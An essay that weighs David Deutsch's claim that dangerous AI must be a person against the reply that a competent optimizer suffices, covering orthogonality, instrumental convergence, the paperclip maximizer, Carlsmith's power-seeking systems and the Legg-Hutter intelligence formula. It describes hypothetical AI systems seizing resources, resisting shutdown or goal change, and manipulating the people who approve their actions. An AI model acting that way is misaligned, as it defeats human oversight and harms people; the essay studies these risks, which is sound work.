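# Does catastrophic AI risk require a person, or only a competent optimizer?

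## Two meanings of "intelligence" and why they matter for AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence will do very large and lasting damage to the world. People who worry about it usually picture a machine that is extremely good at achieving its goals and has goals nobody would want. Some critics, led by David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded the field of quantum computation, think this picture combines incompatible things. Deutsch expects a true artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that thinks in the human sense, to exist one day. But he expects it to be a person, with a person's creativity and ability to change its mind about what to pursue, and he regards anything less as a tool.

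Some of this disagreement is about the word "intelligence." Deutsch uses it for the power to create new understanding. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, two of the best-known writers on AI risk, use it for skill at reaching goals. If a machine had a great deal of that skill and no understanding, Bostrom could call it superintelligent and Deutsch could call it a moron, and they might be describing the same behavior. Philosophers call a dispute verbal when it disappears once the parties stop using the contested word. For example, two people who argue over whether a hot dog is a sandwich agree on all the facts about the hot dog. It is much less obvious that Deutsch and Bostrom agree on all the facts about the machine.

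### Intelligence as the power to explain

Deutsch has what may be called a thick conception of intelligence, one that includes creativity, choice of goals and personhood. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he reserves the term "thinking" for processes that create understanding. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that a thinker gains new knowledge by guessing at an explanation, criticizing the guess and guessing again. This explanatory creativity differs from a search among predefined options. A chess program searches possible continuations for one that leads to checkmate, but it cannot question whether checkmate is worth pursuing. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also decide mid-game to play the most interesting move instead, or refuse to play. Deutsch regards goals as ideas like any others, which a thinker creates and revises as it goes along. He calls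 anything that can do all this a person, whether it runs on neurons or silicon. He also thinks that persons do not come in higher and lower grades. According to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he claims in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* that human beings can explain anything that has an explanation, and that a real artificial intelligence would be a "universal explainer" in the same way.

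### Intelligence as skill at reaching goals

The other conception, instrumental intelligence, is the ability to find effective means to a goal, whatever the goal is. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would fit dogs and robots as well as people. They found that nearly all psychologists' definitions describe an individual who deals with an environment and succeeds or fails by the standard of some unspecified goal. Most also stress learning, which implies that the individual doesn't know everything about the environment in advance. Legg and Hutter combined these features in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general".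 Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), considers a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its goals. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) still starts from Legg and Hutter's definition and calls it similar to many others, but objects to the preference for simple hypotheses on which they base their mathematical version.

None of these authors denies that creativity exists or that it helps. Russell counts thinking, learning and inventing as parts of intelligence because they contribute to successful action. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities, and they leave the list of capacities open, partly because a machine might have some that humans lack. They also object that defining intelligence in terms of creativity or consciousness only moves the difficulty to defining those terms. That is a fair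 objection about measurement, but it doesn't refute Deutsch's claim that creativity is a real and separate thing, which present machines lack. The two conceptions may still be hard to keep separate, because perhaps nothing can reach its goals in a very wide range of environments without creating explanations. In that case, chess programs would meet only one of the two definitions, but the most capable systems would meet both.

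Bostrom chose the thinner notion because he wanted to predict what different kinds of machine would do, and he thought words of praise like "rational" got in the way. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on Tuesday over the mildest ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought him irrational, but Bostrom takes no position on this, because the man might still be superb at planning, which would matter to anyone who had to deal with him. Bostrom writes that a system might likewise fail to meet substantial standards of reason or morality and be "nevertheless very powerful". Deutsch's test for personhood is a different standard from Parfit's, but one can respond to it in the same way. Even if a machine does not really think, we still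 need to know what it will do.

### Final goals and the paperclip maximizer

Answering that requires knowing the machine's goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. If someone takes a second job to pay for a sailing boat, the job is an instrumental goal, and sailing is a final goal if she wants it for its own sake.

Bostrom claims that "more or less any level of intelligence" can go together with "more or less any final goal". He calls this the orthogonality thesis because intelligence and goals can be pictured as two axes at right angles, with a possible agent at almost every point on the graph. "More or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with a strong desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis draws some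 support from David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire, though Bostrom argues that it could hold even if Hume was wrong.

The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, and doesn't establish how likely a real machine is to end up with a terrible goal. Bostrom also notes that it doesn't make it easy to give a superintelligence a goal of one's choice. If the thesis is true, we can't assume that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be wise enough not to be. But the thesis depends entirely on the instrumental sense of "intelligence". If intelligence includes the ability to question and replace one's own goals, as Deutsch thinks, then a highly intelligent agent that can never question its goal is a contradiction in terms.

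The standard illustration is the paperclip maximizer. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) describes a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its makers meant no harm but made a mistake when they designed its goals. The machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists every attempt to change its goal.

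The example is deliberately silly, but the reasoning behind it applies to other goals. In the later paper, Bostrom applies it to a machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. More computers would let it calculate more decimals, so it has an instrumental reason to acquire matter and energy. It would calculate fewer if someone switched it off or replaced its goal, even with a better one, so it also has instrumental reasons to stay on and to protect its current goal. Humans own much of the available matter, are made of matter themselves, and might try to switch the machine off. The argument doesn't require the machine to hate people or to be conscious. Bostrom expects agents with very different final goals to share these instrumental ones, an idea called instrumental convergence.

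He hedges it more than his popularizers do. He says the reasons hold "in many situations", and an agent with poor technology, or with rivals as strong as itself, may not find endless expansion worthwhile. An agent that wants decimals of pi may for a while do best by cooperating with people and being useful to them, and the worry is about what happens when that is no longer the best way to get them.

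A takeover like that would end human history, but a much smaller disaster would still count as a catastrophe. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, note that catastrophic risk is the larger category. It includes any event that does very large and lasting damage, even if most of humanity survives. Existential risk is the part of it that threatens the survival of the species or, on the broader usage common in this debate, its whole future. If an AI system knocked out a continent's electricity for several years, that would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive it. The difference matters for the argument with Deutsch because a machine could presumably cause the smaller disaster with less ability. Someone could think that only a creative mind could defeat the whole of humanity and still fear that a mindless system might kill millions.

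### The critics' dilemma

The critics' position is easiest to grasp as a dilemma. An advanced AI is either a person or it is not.

If it is, Deutsch says, it could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are", but no more so. He expects faster hardware to speed up human thought too, and he thinks human brains can in principle think anything an AGI can. His remedy is to bring AGIs up as members of society with full rights, as open societies already do with their children. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker hosted by the podcaster Joseph Walker, Deutsch said that the most likely route to an AGI disaster would be a slave revolt by artificial people whom we had put to forced labor. He also guessed that at most one child in 100 million or so grows up to be a serious danger to society. Even so, an AGI as dangerous as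 people would be very dangerous, since human beings have started world wars. The critics deny that AGI would be dangerous in some new way that calls for new remedies.

If an AI is not a person, Deutsch holds that it is a program like those we already have. He describes such programs with an old teaching acronym, TOM, for Totally Obedient Moron, because they have no idea what they are doing or why. In the conversation that Walker hosted, he compared the safety of AI to the safety of driverless cars, where the public argues about how many deaths it will accept and engineers then build to that standard. He found the subject important enough but rather boring. On this view, a tool can kill people if it fails or if a bad person uses it as a weapon, but it cannot outwit the people who want to stop it.

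The paperclip maximizer is neither a tool in the usual sense nor a person in Deutsch's sense, because it makes its own plans but never reconsiders its goal. Bostrom meant it that way. In 2003 he warned against thinking of a general superintelligence as "a mere tool" and against expecting it to have human motives. He thought it might want only to serve humanity and have no wish to free itself. Pinker, who is skeptical of doom scenarios and calls the paperclip story preposterous, pressed Deutsch on the same point. He could not see why a powerful computer with a fixed goal should ever care about its freedom. Deutsch answered, "I wouldn't call it general". He said that a system cannot be both creative and obedient, and that one that cannot go beyond the ideas its makers allowed for will eventually hit a problem it cannot solve.

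That answer contains two claims. The first is about what to call a machine with a fixed goal, which is a matter of definition. The second is a prediction that such a machine will get stuck. If the prediction is right, the paperclip maximizer would stall long before it used up the Earth, probably the first time people tried something clever to stop it.

The competence reply disputes the second half of the dilemma. It holds that catastrophe requires only sufficiently competent optimization, whether or not the system is a person. Optimization here means steering events toward outcomes that rank high on some ordering and would otherwise be unlikely. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, writes that we need not suppose that consciousness emerges in the machine and makes up its own objectives. Humans will supply the objectives, but they are bad at saying exactly what they want, and "a highly competent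 machine" will pursue the objectives they state. On this account the Totally Obedient Moron is the problem, because it carries out its makers' instructions extremely well and they discover too late that those instructions didn't match what they wanted.

Whether that defeats Deutsch depends on how much competence the argument requires. A machine that can overcome a worldwide effort to stop it must be competent at many things, including some that nobody has done before. Bostrom's own 2003 definition of superintelligence included "scientific creativity" and "general wisdom", which sounds much like the thick conception. So a critic can suspect that the reply starts with a mere optimizer and then gives it a person's abilities when the scenario requires them. A defender of the reply can suspect that Deutsch has ruled out the dangerous machine only by definition, which would offer little protection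 if somebody built it.

Deutsch has said what would change his mind about a machine. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he was responding to a proposal from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. If a future GPT-8 solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it solved it, Deutsch would accept this as convincing evidence of general intelligence. But this is a test for personhood, and the competence reply is that personhood is irrelevant. Testing that reply would mean examining how far machines that fail Deutsch's standard can get against people who are trying to stop them, and whether they ever pursue anything their makers did not intend. Neither question requires the word "intelligence", so it remains to be seen whether the two sides still expect different things of real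 systems when they stop using it.

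## The case that only a person could be so dangerous

A machine that shut down the world's power grids would do the same harm whether or not it met Deutsch's definition of AGI. His case for calm rests on claims about how programs and minds work, which can be judged without agreeing on what "AGI" means. He thinks that programs with fixed goals become more skillful by considering fewer possibilities, and that creative minds get worse at solving unexpected problems when they are forced to serve a single goal. He also thinks that when a machine makes someone rich or powerful, the credit belongs to the idea behind the machine. If he is right, people should be able to stop any machine that isn't a person by being more creative than it is.

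Deutsch argues that if understanding comes only from conjecture and criticism, as Popper held, then anything that creates it must do so in fundamentally the way we do, whatever its hardware. He thinks we would need the concepts we already use for human beings, such as culture, morality and disobedience, to make sense of such a thing, so he sees no reason not to call it a person.

In *The Deutsch Files I*, the investor Naval Ravikant and the podcaster Brett Hall interview Deutsch, and Hall explains why disobedience belongs in that list. He regards creativity as a kind of disobedience, because a physicist who wants to improve on general relativity has to reject some part of it. He adds that if OpenAI's programmers made a ChatGPT that refused to chat, it might well be an AGI, and they would discard it as a failed program.

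### How chess engines get better

Any chess position has a finite tree of possible continuations, made up of each legal move, each reply to it, and so on. A chess engine searches this tree for a branch that ends in checkmate or, failing that, a draw. With about thirty legal moves in a typical position, three moves by each side already make about 700 million sequences, and most games last far longer. The engine therefore has to ignore nearly all of the tree, and its strength depends on ignoring the right parts. Deutsch holds that every improvement since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from further narrowing the search to branches likely to lead to the goal, which never changes.

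He extends this to the whole field, writing that all the work that has ever made AI more capable has gone into narrowing the range of what programs can consider. Of a chess engine's inability to question its goal, he writes, "That disability is the very means by which it plays chess." He does not see it as an oversight for a later version to fix. On this view, a stronger program is no closer to being a person, and anyone who wants to build a person will have to give up defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

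"Every improvement" is too strong as history, because faster computers also made engines better by letting them examine more positions. But Deutsch is surely right that an engine's skill doesn't require any ability to question the point of chess. This is less comforting than it may seem, because the best human players lose to these narrow programs, and being able to invent a new game doesn't help them win. Their advantages over the engine, such as being able to switch it off, all lie outside the game.

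Deutsch knows that chess is a special case. He calls narrowing a good approach for "a fixed goal under fixed constraints" but exactly the wrong one for seeking a better goal under unknown constraints, which he expects an AGI to do. The paperclip maximizer fits neither case, because it must pursue a fixed goal under unknown constraints. Deutsch needs a separate argument that such a machine would fail.

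### One goal and many surprises

Deutsch gave Pinker an example in the conversation that Walker hosted. Suppose that in 1900 somebody had built a machine to work out how to produce as much electricity as people would want in 2000. Uranium was one answer, but physicists had only just discovered radioactivity, and nobody would have listed uranium among the ideas the machine needed to cover. If its makers had confined it to the ideas on their list, it would never have invented nuclear power, and Deutsch expects that it would eventually have stopped making progress. He thinks the same applies to modest problems, because small improvements always run out too. He points out that the knowledge that won the Second World War included pure mathematics and skill at crossword puzzles.

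Pinker accepted this about knowledge but asked why it should hold for goals. A thermostat's goal is to reach a set temperature, and a much cleverer machine might be free to think about anything while pursuing the one goal we gave it. Deutsch replied that a creative system always faces conflicts between goals. The machine of 1900 would have had to choose between steam, electrochemistry and solar energy. To do so, it would have needed to be able to change its values, because otherwise it would have exhausted the possibilities that its original values allowed.

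This reply seems to confuse a change of means with a change of final goal. Steam and solar energy are means of producing electricity, and a machine can switch between them without changing its final goal. Deutsch has a stronger argument where the final goal is vague. "As much electricity as we want" leaves open how much smoke or danger we would accept, and a machine might need new values to settle that, though a machine that counts paperclips would not. Deutsch could also point to the crossword solvers, who presumably didn't take up crosswords to win a war. Perhaps a single-minded machine would never pursue the useless-looking interests from which some of the best ideas come. But if it worked out that idle curiosity often leads to useful ideas, it would have a reason to set aside some time for it.

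His other evidence comes from human prehistory. Deutsch writes that the more someone's creativity runs in a "monomaniacal channel", the worse they become at overcoming unforeseen difficulties, and he thinks this happened to our ancestors for "thousands of centuries". They could make clothes and campfires. A child who learned to light a fire by watching an adult cut a groove in some wood and gather kindling had to guess what each step was for, which Deutsch counts as creative thought. Yet progress was so slow that nobody in a typical generation benefited from it. If people had used their creativity to innovate, even by accident, each innovation would have created openings for others, and progress would have accelerated.

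Deutsch infers that people in static cultures used their creativity to copy their elders faithfully. These cultures lasted because they trained children to dread anything new. The adults were "reduced to AIs", in his phrase, with exquisite skills but no ability even to consider doing otherwise. He notes that they failed to solve unexpected problems and stagnated, rather than turning the planet into paperclips. He expects the same of an AGI project that gets that far and fails.

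We know very little about what people thought a hundred thousand years ago, and the long stagnation may have had other causes, such as populations too small to produce many ideas. Deutsch grants in a footnote that population matters but denies that it has ever mattered most, and offers ancient Athens as a counterexample. Even if he is right about the cause, the societies he describes punished new ideas for being new, whereas a paperclip maximizer would not object to a new idea that led to more paperclips. So the example may show what happens when a society forbids novelty rather than what happens when an agent wants only one thing. Moreover, on Deutsch's own account, even badly impaired creativity was enough for these people to rapidly become the top predator and outclass every other large animal.

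### A machine told to make a trillion dollars

In *David Deutsch*, a 2022 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed a case in which only the inventor has a creative mind. Suppose Patel trained a program on financial history and asked it to make him a trillion dollars on the stock market. The program wouldn't be an AGI, but wouldn't it be very powerful?

Deutsch answered that if Patel wanted power, he might do better to invent a weapon, a better mousetrap, or, if nobody had thought of it yet, the paperclip. An inventor could make a fortune from the paperclip, and all of that value would come from the idea. Deutsch said the same of a "dumb arbitrage machine", a program that profits from price differences by finding trades more complicated than anyone else is attempting. If it made its owner rich, the value would have come from the owner's idea of how to search for such trades.

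Patel objected that this describes older software, in which people wrote the rules. AlphaZero, the game-playing program from Google DeepMind, started as an almost blank neural network and learned to win at Go. If a blank network were given the financial record and found the right trades, he argued, it would be fair to say the AI had figured them out. Deutsch accepted that this was possible in chess but not in the economy, where most value comes from new knowledge and arbitrage can capture only a little. He said "no AI could" have had the idea that a smartphone would be good to have, which somebody had when most people thought it wouldn't work.

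Part of this exchange is about who deserves the credit, which has no bearing on safety. If an arbitrage machine emptied the world's pension funds, pensioners would lose just as much whether the key idea came from the machine or its programmer. The rest is a prediction that a machine without creativity can produce only a limited amount of value. That may be true, but one can become powerful without producing anything. Thieves, fraudsters and conquerors take value that others have created, and causing a catastrophe requires only destroying it. Deutsch granted that a machine could make its owner a lot of money by skimming, but he didn't say how much it could skim or what would happen if it went beyond legal trades.

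### Outthinking a machine that has no new ideas

Deutsch has a high opinion of what uncreative systems can do, so by "moron" he doesn't mean something clumsy. He gave Patel the example of a wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest. The wolf has never seen that pattern of trees before, and it has to avoid each one and catch the rabbit in a way that no wolf has done before. Deutsch thinks it does this with a program in its genes that is more sophisticated than anything in robotics. He sees no creativity in this, because the same program would make the next wolf do the same thing in the same circumstances.

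The program has gaps, though. A dog stuck in a bush shakes itself to get out. If that fails, it stays stuck, because it has no concept of making its position temporarily worse to escape. Deutsch adds that this trick isn't especially complicated and that evolution could easily have provided it if the dog's ancestors had often needed it.

This suggests that people could beat an uncreative machine by finding a situation its program doesn't cover. The machine might respond excellently to everything its designers or its training prepared it for, but in that situation it could not invent an explanation of what had gone wrong. People could invent one, and could think of a new plan if their first failed. Some of Deutsch's admirers conclude that humanity would not find it hard to stop an AI that isn't a person. Deutsch also thinks that we would have time, because a machine would have to do experiments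 to improve its hardware, and these would not be instantaneous however fast it thought.

He told Naval and Hall that he can't take seriously any threat to civilization from outside, including AIs, dictators and terrorists. He thinks only sufficiently bad mistakes by our own civilization could be an existential threat. His own example is an ideology of hating that civilization, but building the wrong machine and connecting it to everything might also be such a mistake.

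This claim would do the most to reassure people, and it is plausible for a long contest in which they know what they are facing, but weaker for a short one. Any trapper can outthink a wolf, yet some wolves have killed people. Catastrophe depends on how much damage a machine does before someone finds the gap, and on whether anyone realizes in time that it needs to be stopped. The gaps may also be smaller than the dog example suggests, since a program trained on an enormous record of human trickery would know many more tricks than a dog inherits. There is also some evidence against Deutsch's confidence that such programs have no new ideas. After an OpenAI model found a higher bound than the mathematician Paul Erdős had expected in an elementary geometry question, the number theorist Arul Shankar, quoted in Physics World, credited current models with original ideas.

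### When the machine is a person

Deutsch writes that there will no doubt be criminals and enemies of civilization among artificial people (AGIs), just as there are among humans. The philosopher Daniel Dennett worried that nobody could punish them, since a being that can keep copies of itself has little to fear from imprisonment or dismantling. Deutsch answers that a running copy needs hardware, so an AGI that copied itself would have to share its possessions with the copy, and that courts could fine it. He compares an AGI that used backups to evade the consequences of its crimes to a gangster boss who sends his underlings to take the blame, and says the law has ways of dealing with such people.

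Deutsch denies that AGIs could be to us as we are to insects. He argues from the theory of computation, which holds that a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. He takes the brain to be universal in this sense, and concludes that it can in principle think anything an AGI can. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that some minds might have concepts that we could never grasp, just as apes can't grasp quantum mechanics. Deutsch told Patel that if special hardware made such concepts possible, that hardware would just be another computer, and we could add an artificial version of it to our own brains.

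*Notes on “Superintelligence” by Nick Bostrom* (2016), a scathing post on the blog Conjectures and Refutations, turns this into an argument against the whole subject. It argues that if there could be a qualitatively different kind of intelligence, then science and critical discussion are not universal methods of finding the truth. Bostrom's book relies on those methods, so by his own reasoning it would be pointless. But Bostrom could think that our methods are good enough for writing about machines and still doubt that they reach everything. The danger also doesn't depend on thoughts that we could never understand. A burglar's plan can work even if the homeowner is fully able to understand it, as long as the burglar thinks of it first.

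That makes speed important. Deutsch replies that the same hardware will speed up human thought and expand human memory, and he notes that people have thought with tools since they invented writing. Patel wasn't convinced that anyone could increase a brain's speed and memory so easily. Deutsch's argument shows at most that the gap could close eventually, but the risk depends on how long that takes. If an AGI thought a thousand times as fast as we do, it would get through almost three years of thinking in a day. We would want our own upgrade before the AGI became hostile, and nobody has explained why the upgrade should come first.

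Some of Deutsch's sympathizers disagree about this. A blogger influenced by him published *Why I am No Longer an AI Doomer* on Deep Dish, and hundreds of readers responded. The follow-up, *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, discusses a reader's question about what we would do with a serial killer who thinks at the speed of light. The blogger had put the question to Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani, who host the podcast *Increments* and share much of Deutsch's philosophy.

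Masrani was unworried, arguing that a human with a laptop already thinks at the speed of silicon, so the big change came when people invented computers. He also argued that thought is not the bottleneck. For example, scientists still don't know for certain why we sleep. An AGI could quickly generate and simulate theories, but it would then have to recruit volunteers and build equipment like anybody else. Chugg agreed about the bottleneck but thought it "just false" that people have handed most of their thinking over to computers. He argued that creative work still happens mostly in the head, so a person with a computer will always be slower than a machine that does none of its thinking at human speed. He asked Masrani to imagine a copy of the Earth on which everyone had a silicon brain, and suggested that the two societies would diverge rapidly.

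The blogger sided with Chugg. His argument should trouble followers of Popper in particular, because it starts from their view that new knowledge begins with conjecture. If that is right, much progress can happen between experiments, and an AGI that had every book ever written could think productively for a very long time before it needed to interact with the physical world again. The blogger still calls superintelligence incoherent if it means having knowledge that humans could never gain, but he concedes that very fast thought is "a big advantage" and might make an AGI a far greater threat than any human child.

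The blogger still accepts much of Deutsch's view. He expects an AGI to be a universal explainer that could teach us whatever it knew, listen to reason and work around any built-in instinct that conflicted with its best moral ideas. Some others in this camp go further and argue that a mind that understood more than we do would also be morally better. The blogger is more cautious, because serial killers and ruthless dictators are universal explainers too. He wants extremely capable tools and, for now, no artificial people. Deutsch, who dislikes the precautionary principle, would not accept that, but his argument does not seem to rule it out. If AGIs are as dangerous as humans and think much faster, caution about creating them seems reasonable even for someone who thinks they would deserve full rights.

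### The claims without the definition

Three of Deutsch's claims don't depend on the words "AGI" and "person". His account of chess engines concerns programs that already exist, and his argument that brains are universal computers doesn't need a definition of either word. His claim about obsession also survives, but it covers less than he wants. It concerns creative minds that someone has made to serve a particular purpose, and it may not apply to a machine that never had any other.

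Deutsch's claim that nothing less than an AGI could have had the idea for the smartphone has a more serious problem. If a machine came up with the next idea of that kind, he could call it an AGI, so his prediction could never fail. To be testable, the claim has to say in advance what kind of machine couldn't have such an idea, for instance a program trained to meet a fixed objective. If we make the same change to the claim that people can out-create a non-person, it becomes the bold prediction that people will always be able to defeat a program of that kind.

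The definition also guarantees that every machine is either a person or a tool. Without it, Deutsch needs another reason to think that nothing lies in between, and he has one, since he doesn't believe that personhood comes in levels "in any serious sense". The blogger at Deep Dish agrees, and calls the ability to create explanations a binary attribute that humans have and that animals and present AIs lack. But even if that ability is all or nothing, it doesn't follow that whatever has it must also be free to choose its goals. Pinker suggested to Deutsch that a system might be creative about the problem we set it, such as finding a new cure, without craving freedom in anything else. If that is possible, a machine could be inventive in pursuing a goal that it never questions. People could not count on being more creative than the machine, and Deutsch's plan to bring AGIs up as free members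 of society might not change its goal.

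## The reply that competence is enough

The competence reply can grant Deutsch a great deal. Its defenders can accept his definition of a person and agree that no existing machine is one, and even that no machine ever will be. They deny that this would make machines safe. Their argument has four premises:

1. The damage a system does depends on what it brings about, not on whether it is a person.
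2. A system can steer events toward an outcome without being a person.
3. Such a system could steer well enough to cause a catastrophe, even if people tried to stop it.
4. There is a real chance that people will build a system that capable and that it will steer toward something catastrophic.

Conclusion: there is a real chance that a system that is not a person will cause a catastrophe.

Premises 1 and 2 are conceptual, so we can judge them by thinking about what the words mean. Deutsch seems to accept both, since the wolf in his example has no creativity but still kills the rabbit. Premises 3 and 4 are factual. We can't work out from definitions alone whether an uncreative machine could withstand people who want to stop it, or what the machines that people build will aim at. Someone who accepted only the conceptual premises could conclude that the paperclip maximizer is a coherent idea,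 but not that one will ever exist.

### Searle's objection and Bostrom's answer

Another of Bostrom's critics, the philosopher John Searle, objected on grounds of consciousness rather than creativity. Searle was famous for arguing that a computer could answer questions in Chinese without understanding the language, because it would only be shuffling symbols according to rules. In October 2014 he reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and concluded that computers rising up to kill us are not a real danger. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, quotes his reason that such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, says more plainly that the most powerful computer in the world no more wants anything than a table does. On this view, people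 can still misuse computers, as they can misuse fire, but computers won't do anything to us of their own accord.

Searle anticipated the objection that only behavior matters. He agreed that it doesn't matter whether a machine is conscious if its job is to fly a plane or win at chess. But he argued that if we fear a machine with malicious motives, it matters whether the malice is real, and that it can't be real without consciousness.

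This is a reasonable argument against fearing malice, but the paperclip maximizer has no malice. Bostrom had already answered Searle by name in an endnote to the book Searle was reviewing. Müller and Cannon quote the note, in which Bostrom makes no assumption about whether a superintelligent machine could have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about something. He believes it could, but adds that this "seems irrelevant to the concerns of this book".

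Hibbard thinks Searle has it backwards, because a machine's danger lies in its behavior. Google worked hard to make its driverless cars safe, though presumably nobody there thought the cars were malicious. He also mentions other dangers that involve no malice, such as a machine that gets its actions approved by modifying the people who approve them.

*AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (VanRullen, 2025) quotes a thought experiment from Russell on the same point. Someone gives you a program and asks whether it threatens humanity. You analyze the code and find that running it will destroy the human race. Then you learn that the program will be conscious while it runs. Russell says that this should make no difference to your prediction. By the same reasoning, learning that the program won't be conscious should not reassure you.

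Russell's example assumes, though, that you have already worked out what the program will do. It shows that consciousness adds nothing to a prediction of disaster you have independent reason to believe, but it can't show that an unconscious program could cause the disaster. VanRullen treats intelligence and consciousness as separate dimensions and holds that existential risk rises with intelligence alone, at least as a first approximation. But he allows that some advanced abilities, perhaps including general reasoning, may require consciousness. In that case, developers couldn't reach those abilities by scaling up unconscious systems.

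Deutsch's position is closer to this scenario than to Searle's argument, with creativity in place of consciousness. Searle's case for calm rests on the absence of real motives, so it would still hold even if an unconscious machine could do everything a conscious one can. Deutsch expects a machine without creativity to fail at things a person can do. Bostrom's endnote therefore works well against Searle, but replacing "true intentionality" with "personhood" doesn't make it work against Deutsch, because in his view personhood affects what a machine can do.

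The discussion of the *Deep Dish* post about AI doom followed the same pattern. A reader objected that it doesn't matter whether an AI has goals of its own, only whether it behaves as if it had them, and that it was premature to call such behavior impossible. The blogger answered that such behavior was possible in the sense that a smashed coffee cup might put itself back together. That is a claim about what machines will do, so the two were no longer arguing about what goals are.

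### Replacing the word "intelligence"

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers stated part of the case for concern without relying on the word "intelligence". He was discussing the intelligence explosion, the idea that a machine more intelligent than its designers could design a still more intelligent one, and so on. One might object that there is no single quantity called intelligence for this process to increase.

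Chalmers replied that any self-amplifying capacity, G, would be enough. A capacity is self-amplifying if an increase in it brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to create systems that have it. If people can build a machine with more G than they have, and some other ability we care about, H, rises with G, then both will grow with each generation of machines unless something prevents it. For example, G might be skill at designing AI programs and H skill at breaking into computers. In *Searle vs Bostrom*, a forum thread about Searle's review, one commenter cites Chalmers's paper as the reason Searle's arguments don't bear much on AI safety.

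Nothing in this requires the machine to be a person, but the substitution shifts the dispute to whether improvements would continue in "at least the same proportion," which is a strong assumption. Suppose that a machine 10 percent better at design could make only a 5 percent improvement in its successor, which could make only a 2.5 percent improvement in the next, and so on. The total gain would level off at a little over 20 percent. Deutsch would presumably expect something like this from any machine that isn't a person, because he thinks that the big improvements come from new explanations. The competence reply doesn't need an explosion, though, because a machine that never improved itself could still cause a catastrophe if it was capable enough when people switched it on.

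In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines what would make an AI system capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out the three parts of his definition. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy or persuasion. It engages in agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world. It has strategic awareness if those models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment. Carlsmith calls a system with all three properties an APS (Advanced, Planning, Strategically aware) system.

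Carlsmith explains strategic awareness as the ability to work out, about as well as a human could, what would happen if the system had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and to use the answers when making plans. He answers the objection that a machine doesn't *really* plan or understand power by counting a system as having these properties if it has them or comes "close enough to make no predictive difference". His argument would therefore be unaffected if Searle insisted that the machine only seems to plan.

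Carlsmith's definition doesn't mention consciousness, creativity or the choice of one's own goals. It does list scientific research among the tasks, and a follower of Deutsch will object that only a universal explainer could outperform the best scientists. But the definition requires only "some set" of powerful tasks, so a machine that was superb at persuasion and at finding flaws in software might still qualify, even if it was hopeless at physics. Deutsch would have to argue that performing those two tasks at the highest level also requires a person.

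### A score across all environments

Carlsmith's definition sorts systems into those that qualify and those that don't, although he grants that strategic awareness comes in degrees. Other writers have tried to put competence on a scale. Legg and Hutter turned their one-sentence definition of intelligence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E

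Each symbol stands for something fairly simple.

- π is the agent. The formula treats it as a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a similar rule that gives the probability of what the agent will see next and of how much reward it will receive. The reward is a number that tells the agent how well it is doing, as points do in a game.
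- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment receives. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.
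- Σ means that one adds up the weighted results, and Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's total score.

Suppose there were only two environments, a simple game with a 3-bit description and a complicated game with a 10-bit description. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist that played the complicated game perfectly but earned nothing in the simple one would score about 0.001, while an agent that earned half the reward in both would score about 0.063. For the same reason, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, lower than a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

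Planning also raises an agent's score under the formula. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where an agent earns a small reward for resting at the bottom, nothing for climbing, and sixteen times the resting reward for sliding down. An agent that looks only one step ahead will stay on the ground unless it climbs by accident, while one that looks two steps ahead will climb and score higher. The score does not depend on what the agent feels or whether it understands slides, since the definition "places no limits on the internal workings of the agent". The definition applies equally to a program and to a human pushing buttons on a keyboard.

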